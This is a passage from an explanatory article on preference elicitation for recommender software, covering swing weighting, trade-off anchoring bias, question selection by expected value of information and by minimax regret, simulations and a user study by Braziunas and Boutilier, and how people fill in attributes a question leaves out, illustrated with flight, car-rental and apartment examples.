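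When the worst flight is the default, the improved flights are the top anchor outcomes, so swing weighting is another way to value those m outcomes. It needs no lottery, but the user has to give numbers instead of making choices. The last step, making the constants add up to 1, is correct in an additive model but not when factors overlap. In the flight example, the constants of 0.7 and 0.5 add up to 1.2 because both include the effect of class. The software should keep the ratios and set the overall scale from the best and worst flights.

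Swing weighting's starting point, like a worst-outcome default, can also be hard to imagine. In *Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty and ambiguous tradeoffs* (2021), a case study on an invasive species, the researchers considered it unnatural to have an expert judge situations in which all but one attribute were at their worst. They instead started from a reference state and changed one attribute at a time, much as anchor outcomes change one factor of the default. The expert's answers gave them inequalities describing a set of possible weights, so they didn't need a single number for each attribute. They ran the procedure twice with the same expert and reported the second round.

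Trade-offs did slightly better than swing weighting in Fischer's experiments, but they have a bias of their own. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, asked 336 people about apartments that differed in rent, commute and distance to the shops. In a trade-off question, one apartment might have the shortest commute and the highest rent, and the other the longest commute and a lower rent. The participant names the lower rent that would make the two equally good. They calculated each person's weights twice, once from trade-offs against the attribute that person considered most important and once from trade-offs against the least important.

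The two sets of weights should have matched, but the most important attribute averaged 0.592 in the first set and 0.553 in the second, while the middle attribute averaged 0.272 and 0.331. For one participant, the two weights of the middle attribute differed by 0.66. Sun and colleagues attribute the mismatch to people starting from the worst level of the attribute they are adjusting and not moving far enough from it.

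The researchers fitted one set of weights to both kinds of trade-off and concluded that this reduces the bias, because the average weights for the most important and the middle attribute fell between the two extremes. But weights fitted to both sets of answers would be expected to fall in between anyway, so the result doesn't show that they are closer to what people really want. Anchor queries may avoid this particular bias, because people choose between two fixed options instead of adjusting a level themselves.

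## How does a system choose the next question, and how good are its decisions?

No customer will answer questions about every local value in the car-rental model, and most of those values don't affect the recommendation. If every car still available has four doors, for example, the customer's opinion of two-door cars can't change what the software recommends. The software therefore has to estimate how much each possible question would improve the final choice.

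How a system chooses questions and makes recommendations depends on how it represents uncertainty about the user's utilities. Bayesian software assigns a probability to every possible utility and recommends the outcome with the highest average utility. Worst-case software tracks only which utilities fit the answers so far, and recommends the outcome whose largest possible shortfall from the best outcome is smallest. Braziunas and Boutilier took the Bayesian approach in 2005 and the worst-case approach in 2007.

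Suppose the traveller can choose between two flights:

- the direct flight: 7 hours in business with no connection;
- the connecting flight: 4 hours in business with one connection.

The software already knows the utilities of the anchor outcomes and the default, so it has the scaling constants, 0.7 and 0.5. It doesn't know the local value of 7 hours in business, which we can call v, or the local value of business with one connection, which we can call w. The utilities of the flights are

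direct flight = 0.3 + 0.7v,

connecting flight = 0.5 + 0.5w.

For this traveller, v is 0.571 and w is 0.6, so the direct flight has a utility of 0.7 and the connecting flight 0.8. The software should book the connecting flight.

### The expected value of a question

Suppose the Bayesian software treats every value of v and w between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The direct flight then has an average utility of 0.65 and the connecting flight 0.75. If the software had to decide now, it would book the connecting flight, which is correct, but only by luck.

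A question is useful only if one of its answers would change the booking. The expected value of information (EVOI) measures how much a question improves the choice on average:

EVOI = P(yes) × (best average utility after a yes) + P(no) × (best average utility after a no) − (best average utility now).

One local bound query asks whether 7 hours in business for sure is better than a 64% chance of 4 hours in business and a 36% chance of 7 hours in coach, all without a connection. The software assigns a 36% probability to a yes. After a yes, v would average 0.82 and the direct flight 0.874, so the software would switch to the direct flight. After a no, it would stay with the connecting flight at 0.75. The average over the two answers is 0.36 × 0.874 + 0.64 × 0.75, or about 0.795. The EVOI is the gain over 0.75, which is about 0.045.

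In 2008 Braziunas and Boutilier gave an example with three flights whose utilities are in dollars. The best flight is worth $420 on average before the question and $464 after it, so the question is worth $44. Using dollars makes it easy to decide whether to ask, because the software can compare the $44 with the value of the user's time and patience.

A different probability would make the question less valuable. It is worth 0.038 at 50% and nothing at 20%, where even a yes would raise the direct flight's average only to 0.72, still below 0.75. At 20%, the software would learn something about the traveller but book the same flight whatever the answer.

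The best question about w uses a probability of 30% and is worth 0.023, about half as much as the best question about v. So the software should ask about the flight it doesn't currently plan to book, whose utility could be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.0, whereas the connecting flight's utility is at least 0.5.

The 64% lottery has a utility of 0.748 for this traveller, who prefers it to the direct flight. The software records a no and books the connecting flight.

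The software could have learned almost as much without a lottery. It already has the local value of 4 hours in coach, 0.714, because that combination is the default. Asking whether the traveller would rather have 7 hours in business or 4 hours in coach, with no connection, is therefore equivalent to a bound query at 71%, and has an EVOI of 0.043. If lotteries take noticeably more effort, the comparison is the better question. This works only when some combination has a known local value close to the right probability.

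### Looking only one question ahead

EVOI values each question as if it were the last, so it can miss the value of asking two questions together. After the traveller says no at 64%, the direct flight has a utility of at most 0.748, just under the connecting flight's average of 0.75. Another question about v is worth nothing, because no answer could make the software switch to the direct flight. The best question about w is worth 0.0006. But the connecting flight could still have a utility as low as 0.5, in which case the direct flight might be better. Knowing both v and w exactly would be worth about 0.011, nearly 20 times as much as the best single question.

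To avoid this problem, the software would have to evaluate whole interviews, including every question it might ask after every possible answer. Braziunas and Boutilier write that the best plan is very difficult to compute, so they look only one question ahead. An EVOI of zero therefore doesn't mean there is nothing left to learn.

### Priors made of uniform pieces

A prior is the probability distribution the software starts with. The flat prior in the example is the simplest kind, but a prior can also reflect knowledge that most travellers give 7 hours in business a fairly high local value. Braziunas and Boutilier build such priors from ranges of local values, each with its own probability spread evenly across it. With enough ranges, these priors can approximate most common distributions.

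A probability distribution made of uniform pieces suits yes-or-no answers. A yes at 64% removes every value below 0.64, and a no removes every value above it. The software cuts the piece containing 0.64 in two, drops the pieces on the wrong side and rescales the rest. The result is still made of uniform pieces, so the software can track the probabilities exactly throughout the interview.

It can also compute the best p exactly. Within a uniform piece, the probability of a yes falls in a straight line as p increases, while the average of the remaining values above p rises in a straight line. Multiplying the two gives a quadratic, so the expected utility after the question is a curve made of quadratic sections. Its peak is at

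p = (m − d₂) ÷ d₁,

provided the result is between 0 and 1. Here m is the best average utility among the outcomes that don't depend on the local value in question, d₂ is the average utility that the outcome under consideration would have if its local value were 0, and d₁ is how much its utility would rise if the local value were 1 instead. For the direct flight, this gives (0.75 − 0.3) ÷ 0.7 = 0.643, which is where the 64% came from.

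The formula gives the break-even point, the local value at which the two flights are equally good. If v is above it, the software should book the direct flight, and if v is below it, the connecting flight. Any other p would group some values of v that favor one flight with those that favor the other. This argument doesn't depend on the shape of the prior, so the formula would also work for a bell curve. The uniform pieces still help because they give exact figures for the averages in the formula and for the EVOI, which the software needs to compare questions.

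The factors keep the calculation manageable. The answer to a question about one combination of attributes can change the average utility only of outcomes that depend on that combination's local value. In the car-rental problem, the software therefore didn't have to go through 61.9 billion cars one by one, and it chose a question in about a second.

The speed also depends on treating all the local values as independent. If the software learns that a customer cares about engine power in a small car, it can't use that to estimate how much they care about it in a large one. Real preferences are probably related in such ways, so the software doesn't use all the information in each answer.

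### Minimax regret

For a new service with no data on earlier customers, any prior would be largely a guess. The worst-case approach does without one. Boutilier (2009), in *Preference Elicitation with Subjective Features*, a set of slides, compares two worst-case rules using three decisions and three utilities that the user might have:

| | Utility 1 | Utility 2 | Utility 3 | Worst utility | Largest regret |
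| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision 1 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Decision 2 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Decision 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

The maximin rule picks the decision with the best worst case, which here is decision 3 because it always gives 2. Boutilier asks whether this is too cautious. It does seem so, since the rule gives up a possible 7 or 8 to avoid the risk of getting 1 instead of 2.

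Minimax regret picks the decision whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the utility of the best decision minus the utility of the one chosen. Decision 2 has a regret of 8 − 7 = 1 under utility function 1, 0 under utility function 2, and 2 − 1 = 1 under utility function 3. Its largest regret is therefore 1, compared with 5 for decision 1 and 6 for decision 3, so the rule picks decision 2.

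In the three-flight example from 2008, the flights' largest possible regrets are $300, $200 and $100. The software books the flight with the $100 figure, so the user loses at most $100 compared with the best of the three.

If the software books the direct flight, the worst case is that the direct flight has a utility of 0.3 and the connecting flight 1.0, a regret of 0.7. If it books the connecting flight, the worst case is that the connecting flight has a utility of 0.5 and the direct flight 1.0, a regret of 0.5. The same rule therefore selects the connecting flight. The Bayesian software also booked that flight, but this rule guarantees that the loss is at most 0.5.

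This guarantee is the main advantage of minimax regret. Boutilier adds that regret can be easier to compute than Bayesian averages, and that it is effective for choosing questions even when priors are available. But minimax regret gives an extremely unlikely case as much weight as a likely one. The 0.5 above requires v to be 1 and w to be 0, which would be true of hardly any traveller. Actual losses are therefore usually smaller than the guarantee suggests.

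### Scoring the questions

Worst-case software needs its own way to choose questions, because it has no probabilities with which to compute an EVOI. In their 2007 method, Braziunas and Boutilier start from two outcomes: the one the software would currently recommend, and the rival that could beat it by the most. The score of a local bound query is

score = scaling constant × size of the coefficient × width of the interval ÷ 2.

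The interval is the range of local values that are still possible. The question is about its midpoint, so either answer halves the interval. The scaling constant converts the change in the local value into a change in total utility. If the constant is uncertain, the software uses the value from the current worst case.

The coefficient is the local value's multiplier in the difference in utility between the two outcomes. In the example, the coefficients of v and w each have size 1. If both flights took 7 hours in business and only one had a connection, v would add the same amount to both, so its coefficient would be 0. In a large problem, most coefficients are 0, which rules out most questions immediately.

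At the start, a question about v has a score of 0.7 × 1 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.35, and one about w has a score of 0.5 × 1 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.25. The software asks about v first. If it always asks the question with the highest score, the interview goes like this:

| Question | Answer | Direct flight | Connecting flight | Recommended flight | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None yet | | 0.30 to 1.00 | 0.50 to 1.00 | Connecting | 0.50 |
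| v at 50% | Yes | 0.65 to 1.00 | 0.50 to 1.00 | Direct | 0.35 |
| w at 50% | Yes | 0.65 to 1.00 | 0.75 to 1.00 | Connecting | 0.25 |
| v at 75% | No | 0.65 to 0.825 | 0.75 to 1.00 | Connecting | 0.075 |
| w at 75% | No | 0.65 to 0.825 | 0.75 to 0.875 | Connecting | 0.075 |
| v at 62.5% | No | 0.65 to 0.738 | 0.75 to 0.875 | Connecting | 0 |

The five answers show that the connecting flight is better, even though they don't determine either flight's exact utility. After the first answer, the software temporarily recommended the direct flight, which was the wrong choice, because the traveller had ruled out the worst possibilities for that flight and the software hadn't yet asked about the connecting one.

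The fourth answer, a no about w, didn't reduce the regret. It lowered the highest possible utility of the connecting flight, but the regret of booking that flight depends on its lowest possible utility. A yes would have raised that lowest utility by 0.125 and removed the regret. So the score measures how much a helpful answer could reduce the regret, and an unhelpful answer may not reduce it.

The Bayesian software stopped after one question and the worst-case software after five, and both booked the right flight. When the Bayesian software stopped, it could still have been wrong by almost 0.25. The extra questions are worthwhile only if the traveller wants protection against unlikely cases. The worst-case software could also have stopped after three answers, with a loss guaranteed to be at most 0.075.

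The score is a heuristic because it considers only one pair of outcomes and ignores how an answer might change the recommendation. In earlier work on regret, Boutilier and colleagues found that heuristics did better in practice than a method with a proven guarantee.

### Comparing different kinds of question

Local comparison queries need a different score because their answers set no fixed bound. The software treats the possible ranges of two local values in the same factor as the sides of a rectangle. An answer cuts the rectangle along the diagonal where the two values are equal. If the worst case is in the part the answer removes, the software moves it to one of the two points where the diagonal meets the rectangle's edge, and the score is the estimated drop in regret.

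Questions about anchor outcomes get a similar score. All the scores estimate a reduction in regret, so the software can compare questions of different kinds.

But the scores don't reflect how much effort each kind of question takes. Braziunas and Boutilier suggest adjusting them to account for this. If a global question scores 0.30 but takes twice as much effort as a local question that scores 0.20, its adjusted score is 0.15, so the software should ask the local one. They didn't make this adjustment in their experiments.

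### Finding the worst case among billions of cars

With two flights, we can find the largest regret by hand. For 186 apartments, a computer can compare each one with the other 185, which takes 34,410 comparisons. A catalogue of 61.9 billion cars has too many pairs to compare this way.

Instead, the software works with a short list of bad cases, each made up of a rival car and a set of utilities. It finds the car whose highest regret across these cases is smallest, then searches for the case that would give that car the most regret. If that regret is higher than in any case on the list, the software adds the new case and chooses again. Otherwise, it stops. The list stays short because most cars are never a serious rival.

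Local queries make the search easier for the software, regardless of how people think. An answer about duration and class limits only the local values of the factor containing those two attributes, so the software can find the worst local values in each factor separately, weight them by the scaling constants and add them up. An answer that ties two factors together, such as a choice between two arbitrary cars, would rule out this shortcut and make the optimization problem harder.

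### The 2005 simulation

Braziunas and Boutilier tested the Bayesian method on the car-rental problem, which has 378 parameters. Some combinations of attributes weren't available, so the software also had to find the best available car. They simulated customers by drawing 30 random sets of utilities from each of three kinds of prior and using each set to answer 100 questions.

The experiments compared well-chosen questions with random ones. The random strategy picked a factor and a combination within it at random, but set p to the average local value of that combination. This made it a fairly strong baseline, since its only weakness was asking about combinations that might not matter.

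The error is how far the recommended car falls short of the best available one. Well-chosen questions cut it by at least half within 50 questions, while random ones cut it by at most 20% in 100. Fifty questions is a lot to ask a customer, but it is only about 3% of the 1,750 needed to narrow down every local value.

The size of the improvement depends on the prior. With flat priors, the recommended car was about 13% worse than the best one before any questions, so halving that error gains the customer at least 6 percentage points. With the bell-shaped priors, it was only slightly more than 2% worse, and 50 questions gained little more than one percentage point. A rental company with good data on its customers could reasonably ask far fewer questions, or none.

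After 20 to 30 questions on average, the EVOI dropped to zero, as it did for the question about v after the traveller's first answer. The software then picked its next question at random. Looking two questions ahead might have helped, but the experiment didn't test that.

The software also started with the utilities of all 26 anchor outcomes, which a realistic interview would have to elicit. Narrowing each one down with five yes-or-no questions would add 130 questions about full outcomes to the 50 local ones.

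### The 2007 simulation

The 2007 experiment removed this advantage. The software now started with only random upper and lower bounds on the anchor utilities and the local values. Braziunas and Boutilier tested six strategies on the car-rental problem and on a database of 186 apartments with eight attributes, five factors and 156 parameters, and averaged the results over 20 simulated users. The strategies were:

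| Questions allowed | How the software chose |
| --- | --- |
| Local comparisons only | The best comparison, or a random one if none had a useful score |
| Local comparisons, then bounds | The best comparison, or a local bound query if no comparison had a useful score |
| Local bounds only | The highest score |
| Local comparisons and bounds | The highest score |
| Local bounds and anchor bounds | The highest score |
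| Local comparisons, local bounds and anchor bounds | The highest score |

In the car-rental problem, every strategy except the first reduced the largest possible regret from 0.30 to 0.05 in fewer than 40 questions. The actual loss was probably smaller than this maximum.

Local comparisons were very effective for about the first ten questions, but on their own they did worse than the strategies with bound queries. Once the software knows the order of the local values, it needs another kind of question to find out whether a combination is near the top or bottom anchor. An interview could therefore begin with the easier local comparisons and switch to lotteries later.

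Only the two strategies with anchor bound queries reduced the regret to zero. Local answers alone can't determine the scaling constants of factors that don't overlap, as Ana and Ben's identical answers showed. Braziunas and Boutilier conclude that software can often avoid global questions, or save them for cases where the user wants a very strict guarantee.

That conclusion depends on the starting bounds, which provided much of the information the four local strategies had about how much each factor counts. With wider bounds, more of the regret would have come from the scaling constants, and the local strategies might have levelled off well above 0.05. A company that knows roughly how much its customers care about price and size can rely on local questions for longer than one that doesn't.

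None of the six strategies used anchor comparison queries or asked the simulated users to choose between two ordinary full outcomes. The two simulations show that software can make good progress with local questions, and that choosing them well matters a great deal. They don't show that local questions lead to better decisions than full comparisons do.

### What simulated users cannot show

A simulated user answers a question about 26 attributes as easily as one about two, never gets tired and never misreads a probability. A simulation therefore can't test whether people find local queries easier. If anything, it is biased towards global questions, because it measures the information they provide but not the effort of answering them.

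The simulated users also fit the software's assumptions exactly. Their utilities were sums of terms for the same 13 factors that the software used, and in 2005 the computer also drew those utilities from the software's prior. The software was therefore right on average about its users before it asked them anything, which a real company can't expect. A wrong prior could lead the software to ask about the wrong combinations and to stop too early.

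Random utilities may also make the task harder in one respect. Almost all real customers prefer a lower price and a safer car, other things being equal, but drawing each local value separately may produce a simulated customer who likes medium prices best. Software given the common preferences in advance would have less to ask about.

Finally, simulated users are programmed to choose between lotteries by expected utility. According to *A Study in Preference Elicitation under Uncertainty*, a University of Waterloo thesis, there is strong evidence that people systematically depart from expected utility, and the standard method can be incompatible with how they choose. If so, sincere answers would lead the software to wrong conclusions, and asking more questions wouldn't correct them.

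### UTPREF: a test with people

Braziunas and Boutilier (2010), in *Assessing regret-based preference elicitation with the UTPREF recommendation system*, tested the approach on forty real users. UTPREF helps students find rental housing. It keeps an incomplete GAI model of each student's preferences and uses minimax regret to recommend an apartment. The researchers examined whether the method finds good apartments, whether people understand and accept minimax regret, and whether the theoretically correct questions give more accurate results.

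In his 2009 slides, Boutilier summarized the lessons of a user study with Braziunas, almost certainly this one, which was still under review. The software found near-optimal choices with much less time and effort than searching a small database. Users found minimax regret understandable and reasonably intuitive, and were very satisfied with the process. They accepted some types of question more readily than others, but Boutilier doesn't name the types there.

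These results are encouraging, since people could have misread the questions, lost patience or rejected the recommendations, problems that a simulation leaves out. However, "near-optimal" is harder to establish for people than for simulated users, whose true utilities are known. A researcher has to infer the best apartment for a person from that person's choices or ratings, which may also contain mistakes. High satisfaction with the whole process also doesn't show whether people found local bound queries easy.

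In the slides, Boutilier also draws a surprising lesson from the study. He writes that additive models are not realistic, but that the machinery needed to elicit GAI models "soundly", including the conditioning sets, is "overkill".

The flight example shows how this could be true. Suppose the software never mentions the conditioning set, and the traveller always imagines the worse level of whatever is missing. Asked about 7 hours in business, the traveller pictures a connection, so the software records a local value of 0.625 instead of 0.571. Asked about business with one connection, the traveller pictures a 7-hour flight, and the software records 0.714 instead of 0.6. If the software has the right utilities for the anchor outcomes and the default, three of the eight flights end up with the wrong utility:

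| Flight | True utility | Estimated utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 hours, business, one connection | 0.800 | 0.857 |
| 7 hours, business, no connection | 0.700 | 0.738 |
| 7 hours, business, one connection | 0.500 | 0.595 |

The errors are as large as 0.095, but they only break two ties and never put a worse flight above a better one. Whichever of the eight flights are available, the traveller gets one as good as any other on offer, so taking care over conditioning sets would not have improved the booking.

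The software can choose wrongly when more options have similar utilities. Suppose a short delay lowers this traveller's utility by 0.08, and the choice is between a delayed 4-hour direct flight in coach, with a utility of 0.72, and a 7-hour direct flight in business, with a utility of 0.70. The software estimates the business flight's utility at 0.738 and wrongly books it. The traveller loses only 0.02 in utility, because an error of this size can't reverse a decision unless the options are close.

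So the "overkill" remark is plausible for problems where attributes outside the factor change the strength of preferences only slightly. The errors grow with the strength of the interaction. For example, a student who would accept a noisy street only if the apartment were very cheap may answer questions about noise quite differently depending on the rent they imagine, so leaving out the rent could lead to a serious mistake.

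The same slide calls additive models unrealistic, so the remark isn't an argument for going back to them. Software can keep the factors and still ask about duration and class together, while being less strict about everything else. In his later course slides, Boutilier marks the details of GAI elicitation as optional but keeps the rule that a local query in a GAI model needs fixed reference values.

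Including "with no connection" adds only three words to a question and removes a possible misunderstanding, so it is worth doing even if the benefit is small. But it is sensible for a designer to shorten the conditioning set when necessary. If the set contains a dozen attributes, the designer can keep only the few that interact most strongly with the factor. People are then more likely to read the question, although their answers are less exact. Forty students looking for housing are too few to show how much the set can be shortened, especially for purchases whose attributes interact more strongly than those of apartments.

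## What if people do not hold the other attributes fixed?

The proof that a local query has a definite answer assumes that every attribute the question leaves out is the same in every option. The person answering has to imagine the flights that way too, but may instead guess different values for the missing attributes in each option. The designer may have left out an attribute that matters, or the fixed values may be so odd that people picture something else.

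### When a low price suggests a bad airline

Suppose price and airline are also attributes, and the software treats each as a separate factor. It asks whether the traveller would rather pay $200 or $350 for a flight. The traveller pictures the usual coach flight, for which saving $150 is worth 0.15 in utility, but suspects that a $200 flight is with a budget airline, which would lower utility by 0.2. The traveller therefore picks the $350 flight. The software records that this person prefers higher prices, so it would book the more expensive of two otherwise identical flights.

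In the proof, R was the utility of everything the question leaves out, and it cancelled because it was the same in all three outcomes. If the person imagines something different for each outcome, there are three such amounts: R_S for the sure outcome, R_T for the top anchor and R_B for the bottom one. The person then prefers the sure outcome when

S + R_S > p(T + R_T) + (1 − p)(B + R_B).

The missing attributes cancel only if R_S equals pR_T + (1 − p)R_B. Otherwise the software assigns the difference to the attributes mentioned in the question.

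The options in a local query all lack the same attributes, so a general distrust of incomplete descriptions doesn't change the answer if the traveller marks every option down equally. Johnson and Levin (1985), in *More than Meets the Eye*, asked people to evaluate televisions from descriptions of varying completeness, and the more information was missing, the less favorable the evaluations were.

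The harm comes from inferring one attribute from another. Huber and McCann showed in 1982 that consumers use their beliefs about how price and quality go together to fill in whichever is missing. In *Information integration in price-quality tradeoffs* (1984), people rated how satisfied they expected to be with ground beef, given its price, its quality or both. Some inferred the quality from the price, while others seemed to give the missing attribute a constant value, which is what answering a local query requires.

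How much people infer from a price probably also depends on the market. In *Fooled by Heteroscedastic Randomness*, De Langhe, van Osselaer and colleagues (2014) point out that in some product categories cheap brands are consistently bad, while expensive ones range from terrible to excellent. This consistency leads buyers to judge quality from price more extremely. If all the cheap airlines a traveller knows are bad, a question with a very low fare at one of its anchors is especially risky, because the traveller may assume that the flight is bad too.

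### How much does a missing attribute change?

Islam, Louviere and Burke (2007), in *Modeling the Effects of Including/Excluding Attributes in Choice Experiments*, showed students descriptions of pizzas and packaged juices one at a time and asked whether they would buy each. Every description included brand and price. Seven other attributes, such as a pizza's delivery time or a juice's percentage of real fruit juice, appeared in only some versions of the survey. Of the 128 ways to include or omit these seven attributes, the researchers used a balanced set of 32. They assigned 18 students to each version, and each student judged 32 products.

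Leaving out an attribute changed the share of products that students would buy by at most 3.4 percentage points. The largest change came from omitting delivery time, which raised the share of pizzas they would buy from 55.3% to 58.7%. Omissions also made choices more consistent. Once the researchers allowed for this, none of the seven pizza omissions had a significant effect on average utility, but four of the juice omissions did. Students were more willing to buy a juice when the number of packs, the sweetening or the packaging material was missing, and less willing when the percentage of real juice was missing.

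The estimates also suggest that students treated a juice with no stated percentage as if it had about 50% real juice (interpolating between the estimated utilities for 40% and 70%), and a pizza with no stated delivery time as if it took about 27 minutes. They may have assumed a typical value from experience or ignored the attribute. Either would be harmless in a local query, as long as they did the same for every option.

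But these are average effects, which would cancel in a local query, and we can't tell from them whether students expected slower delivery from a cheaper pizza. For that we need evidence on trade-offs. Louviere and Islam collected some from 1,152 people, with nearly the same design, in *To Include or Exclude Attributes in Choice Experiments*. They divided the utility of each attribute level by the utility of a dollar to get the amount people would pay for it. These amounts varied widely with the other attributes in the description. For juices, most of the variation depended on whether the description included the percentage of real juice.

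Part of this evidence is weak. Louviere and Islam expected the estimates from all 32 versions to lie within the 95% confidence interval for their average, but individual estimates always scatter more widely than that, especially when each comes from only 18 people. The amounts also changed systematically when particular attributes were omitted, which is more convincing. Even so, people may have inferred the missing values, or just given more weight to the attributes that remained. The two papers also disagree about consistency, since Louviere and Islam found the least random variation when descriptions were complete.

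A local query tells people that the missing attributes are the same for every product, but neither experiment did this. Both also used hypothetical purchases, which may make inference less common. According to *Effects of Construal Level on Omission Detection and Multiattribute Evaluation*, people often overlook missing information but are more likely to notice it when a decision is close in time and they think about it concretely. A traveller about to pay for next week's flight may therefore wonder about the airline more than a student in a survey would.

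Inference is a bigger problem when information is missing for only some of the options. In a series of studies, Kivetz and Simonson (2000), in *The Effects of Incomplete Information on Consumer Choice*, had about 3,000 people choose between options such as health clubs. In each pair, one attribute was given for both options and the others for only one. People gave too much weight to the attribute given for both and interpreted the missing values in favor of the option that was better on it. This can make preferences circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. A local query avoids this by giving the same attributes for every option, so a designer shouldn't add a detail such as "with a hot meal" to only one of them.

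The best way to prevent harmful inferences is to state the attribute that people would otherwise guess. For example, telling people that both flights are with the airline they flew last time removes the reason to suspect the cheaper one. Explaining the price difference also helps, such as by saying that the $200 fare is a sale. Asking people to think about what matters to them before they choose may help too, since Kivetz and Simonson found that buyers who did so were less influenced by missing information.

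### When the factors are wrong

A traveller can hold the other attributes fixed and still give an answer that depends on one the question omits. Suppose, as before, that the traveller minds the budget airline only in coach, where it lowers utility by 0.2. Class and airline then interact, but the software still treats the airline as a separate factor and leaves it out of questions about duration and class.

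Braziunas and Boutilier proved that, with the conditioning set fixed, no other attribute can change the answer to a local query. We can therefore test the assumed factors by varying an outside attribute. If the answer changes, and the person didn't make a mistake, the factors must be wrong.

For example, the traveller has said that a 60% chance of 4 hours in business and a 40% chance of 7 hours in coach is better than 7 hours in business for sure. Those flights were with a regular airline and had no connection, which made the lottery worth 0.72 and the sure flight 0.70. The software now asks the same question about the budget airline. The utilities of the business flights stay the same, but the utility of 7 hours in coach falls from 0.3 to 0.1. The lottery is now worth only 0.64, so the traveller switches to the sure flight.

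The answers differ only if the probability p is between the two local values of 7 hours in business, which are 0.571 with the regular airline and 0.667 with the budget one. At 50%, the traveller would have taken the sure flight both times. The software should therefore repeat two questions with probabilities close to the local value it has already found, one on each side, because the outside attribute might shift that value in either direction.

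Questions close to the local value are also the ones people most often get wrong. Under the earlier S-shaped error curve, which gives a 10% error rate when the options differ by 0.05, a traveller with no interaction would switch by accident 29% of the time, while the traveller in the example would switch 93% of the time. A single switch therefore raises the odds of an interaction only about threefold. With a hundred similar travellers, the difference between 93 switches and 29 would be obvious. A designer can estimate how often people switch by accident by asking some of them the same question twice.

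It is important to find such errors because they don't only affect the local query. Suppose the software always names the regular airline, so that all its local values are correct. It learns that the budget airline lowers the utility of the default flight, 4 hours in coach, by 0.2. Since it treats the airline as separate, it subtracts 0.2 from business flights as well:

| Flight with the budget airline, no connection | True utility | Software's estimate |
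| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 hours in business | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 4 hours in coach | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If these are the only two flights left, the software books the wrong one. No local answer would have contradicted this choice, because all the local questions were about the regular airline.

### Finding the factors from answers

Braziunas and Boutilier left open how to find the factors, though in 2007 they wrote that they were investigating the question. The software could look for them with the 50–50 lotteries that test for additive independence, applied to one pair of attributes at a time. To test class and airline on direct 4-hour flights, it would ask the traveller to choose between an even chance of

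- business with the budget airline, or coach with the regular one

and an even chance of

- business with the regular airline, or coach with the budget one.

The first lottery is worth (1.0 + 0.8) ÷ 2 = 0.9 and the second is worth (1.0 + 0.6) ÷ 2 = 0.8. If class and airline didn't interact, the two lotteries would be equally good.

Four attributes make six pairs. This traveller would have a preference on three of them (duration and class, class and connections, class and airline) and be indifferent on the other three. We can draw a line between each pair that interacts, as in the networks of Bacchus and Grove, and read off the factors {duration, class}, {class, connections} and {class, airline}. The conditioning set of {duration, class} is now {connections, airline}, so we have to mention one more attribute when we ask about duration and class.

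The car-rental problem has 325 pairs of attributes. Its 13 factors have at most five attributes each, so they contain at most 130 pairs, and the model assumes that the remaining 195 or more don't interact. Nobody would answer 195 extra questions, but a designer who uses the same factors for all customers could ask two of these questions to each of two thousand people, which would yield about 20 answers per pair. If a pair doesn't interact, the answers should split about evenly or most people should say "about the same".

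These checks have limits. Each one uses only two values of each attribute, and two attributes may interact in business class but not in coach, so the important checks are worth repeating in another setting. Customers whose interactions run in opposite directions can also cancel out and produce an even split. And if three attributes all interact in pairs, the checks don't show whether a single factor covering all three is necessary or whether three factors of two attributes each are enough.

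Another approach is to collect choices between full outcomes, fit models with different factors, and compare how well they predict choices they weren't fitted to. The comparison needs these separate choices because larger factors can always fit the original answers at least as well as smaller ones. With the pizza data, for example, Islam and colleagues compared two statistical models with the same number of parameters. The model that fitted the students' answers better (0.86 against 0.81, where 1 is perfect) was worse at predicting the half of the survey versions left out of the fitting (0.69 against 0.73).

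### When the default is hard to imagine

Even when the question fixes the right factors, people may not imagine the values it gives them. Someone who lives far from a large airport and has always had to change planes may read "no connection" and still picture the usual trip. The software then records their answer about flights with a connection as an answer about flights without one.

Other defaults are familiar but hard to believe. The earlier query told the traveller that all the flights cost the same, but business class normally costs far more than coach. The traveller may suspect a catch and again infer from a low price that the airline is bad. A simple story can make equal prices believable, such as a voucher that covers any of the flights. The software can also choose a default that fits the catalogue. For each candidate default, it can count how many of the anchor outcomes are on sale,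 and avoid a default that would make people imagine cars or apartments that don't exist.

A believable description may still be unfamiliar. In *Toward Experiential Utility Elicitation for Interface Customization*, Hui and Boutilier (2012) distinguish what people predict they will like from what they like after experiencing it. They studied a PowerPoint toolbar that suggests ways to highlight a phrase. It showed one, five or ten icons, and its best suggestion saved the user zero, two or four formatting steps. The task was either easy or hard, which makes 18 situations.

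Thirteen people answered bound queries from descriptions and screenshots. Another eight formatted ten phrases with each of the two options before answering each query. The software would represent a 70% chance of the best toolbar by showing it in seven of the ten tasks and the worst toolbar in the other three.

People who had tried the toolbars generally valued the help more. The two groups' average utilities differed significantly overall (p < 0.01), but when each of the 18 situations was tested separately, they differed significantly in only one, and we would expect about one by chance from 18 tests at the 5% level. The overall test isn't very reliable either, because it compares 18 averages using only 21 people. Hui and Boutilier believe that the experienced utilities are closer to people's true preferences, but they acknowledge that their experiment can't establish this.

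The hands-on interviews took two hours on average, compared with 30 minutes for the imagined ones, and people got tired. Hui and Boutilier therefore tried two shorter versions. In the first, nine people had a training session with the toolbar and then answered imagined queries. Their utilities were generally lower than those of people with no training, and further from those of the experienced group. Hui and Boutilier suggest that the training showed people how tedious it is to search through icons but was too short to show how much the help saves over time. In the second, which took an hour in total, eight others had the same training plus five hands-on queries. Their answers came closer to those of the experienced group.

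The groups are small, so the pattern is only suggestive. If it is real, a brief demonstration can be worse than none, because people may notice the drawbacks of something new before its benefits. A traveller can't take five business-class flights before the interview, so for flights the practical remedy is to pick a default the traveller knows well. A car-rental company could offer a test drive, and an app can let people try its own settings.

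### Spelling out the defaults

An obvious reply to all these problems is to state the default level of every attribute that might matter. This adds fewer items than it might seem because, as in the earlier count, each fixed value appears only once for all the options.

Stating the defaults should prevent most harmful inferences, provided people read them. It also makes later corrections easier. Suppose the designer later finds that class and airline interact. If the software named the regular airline in its questions, the old answers are still valid, because they describe flights on that airline. Otherwise, nobody knows which airline each traveller had in mind, and the software has to ask again.

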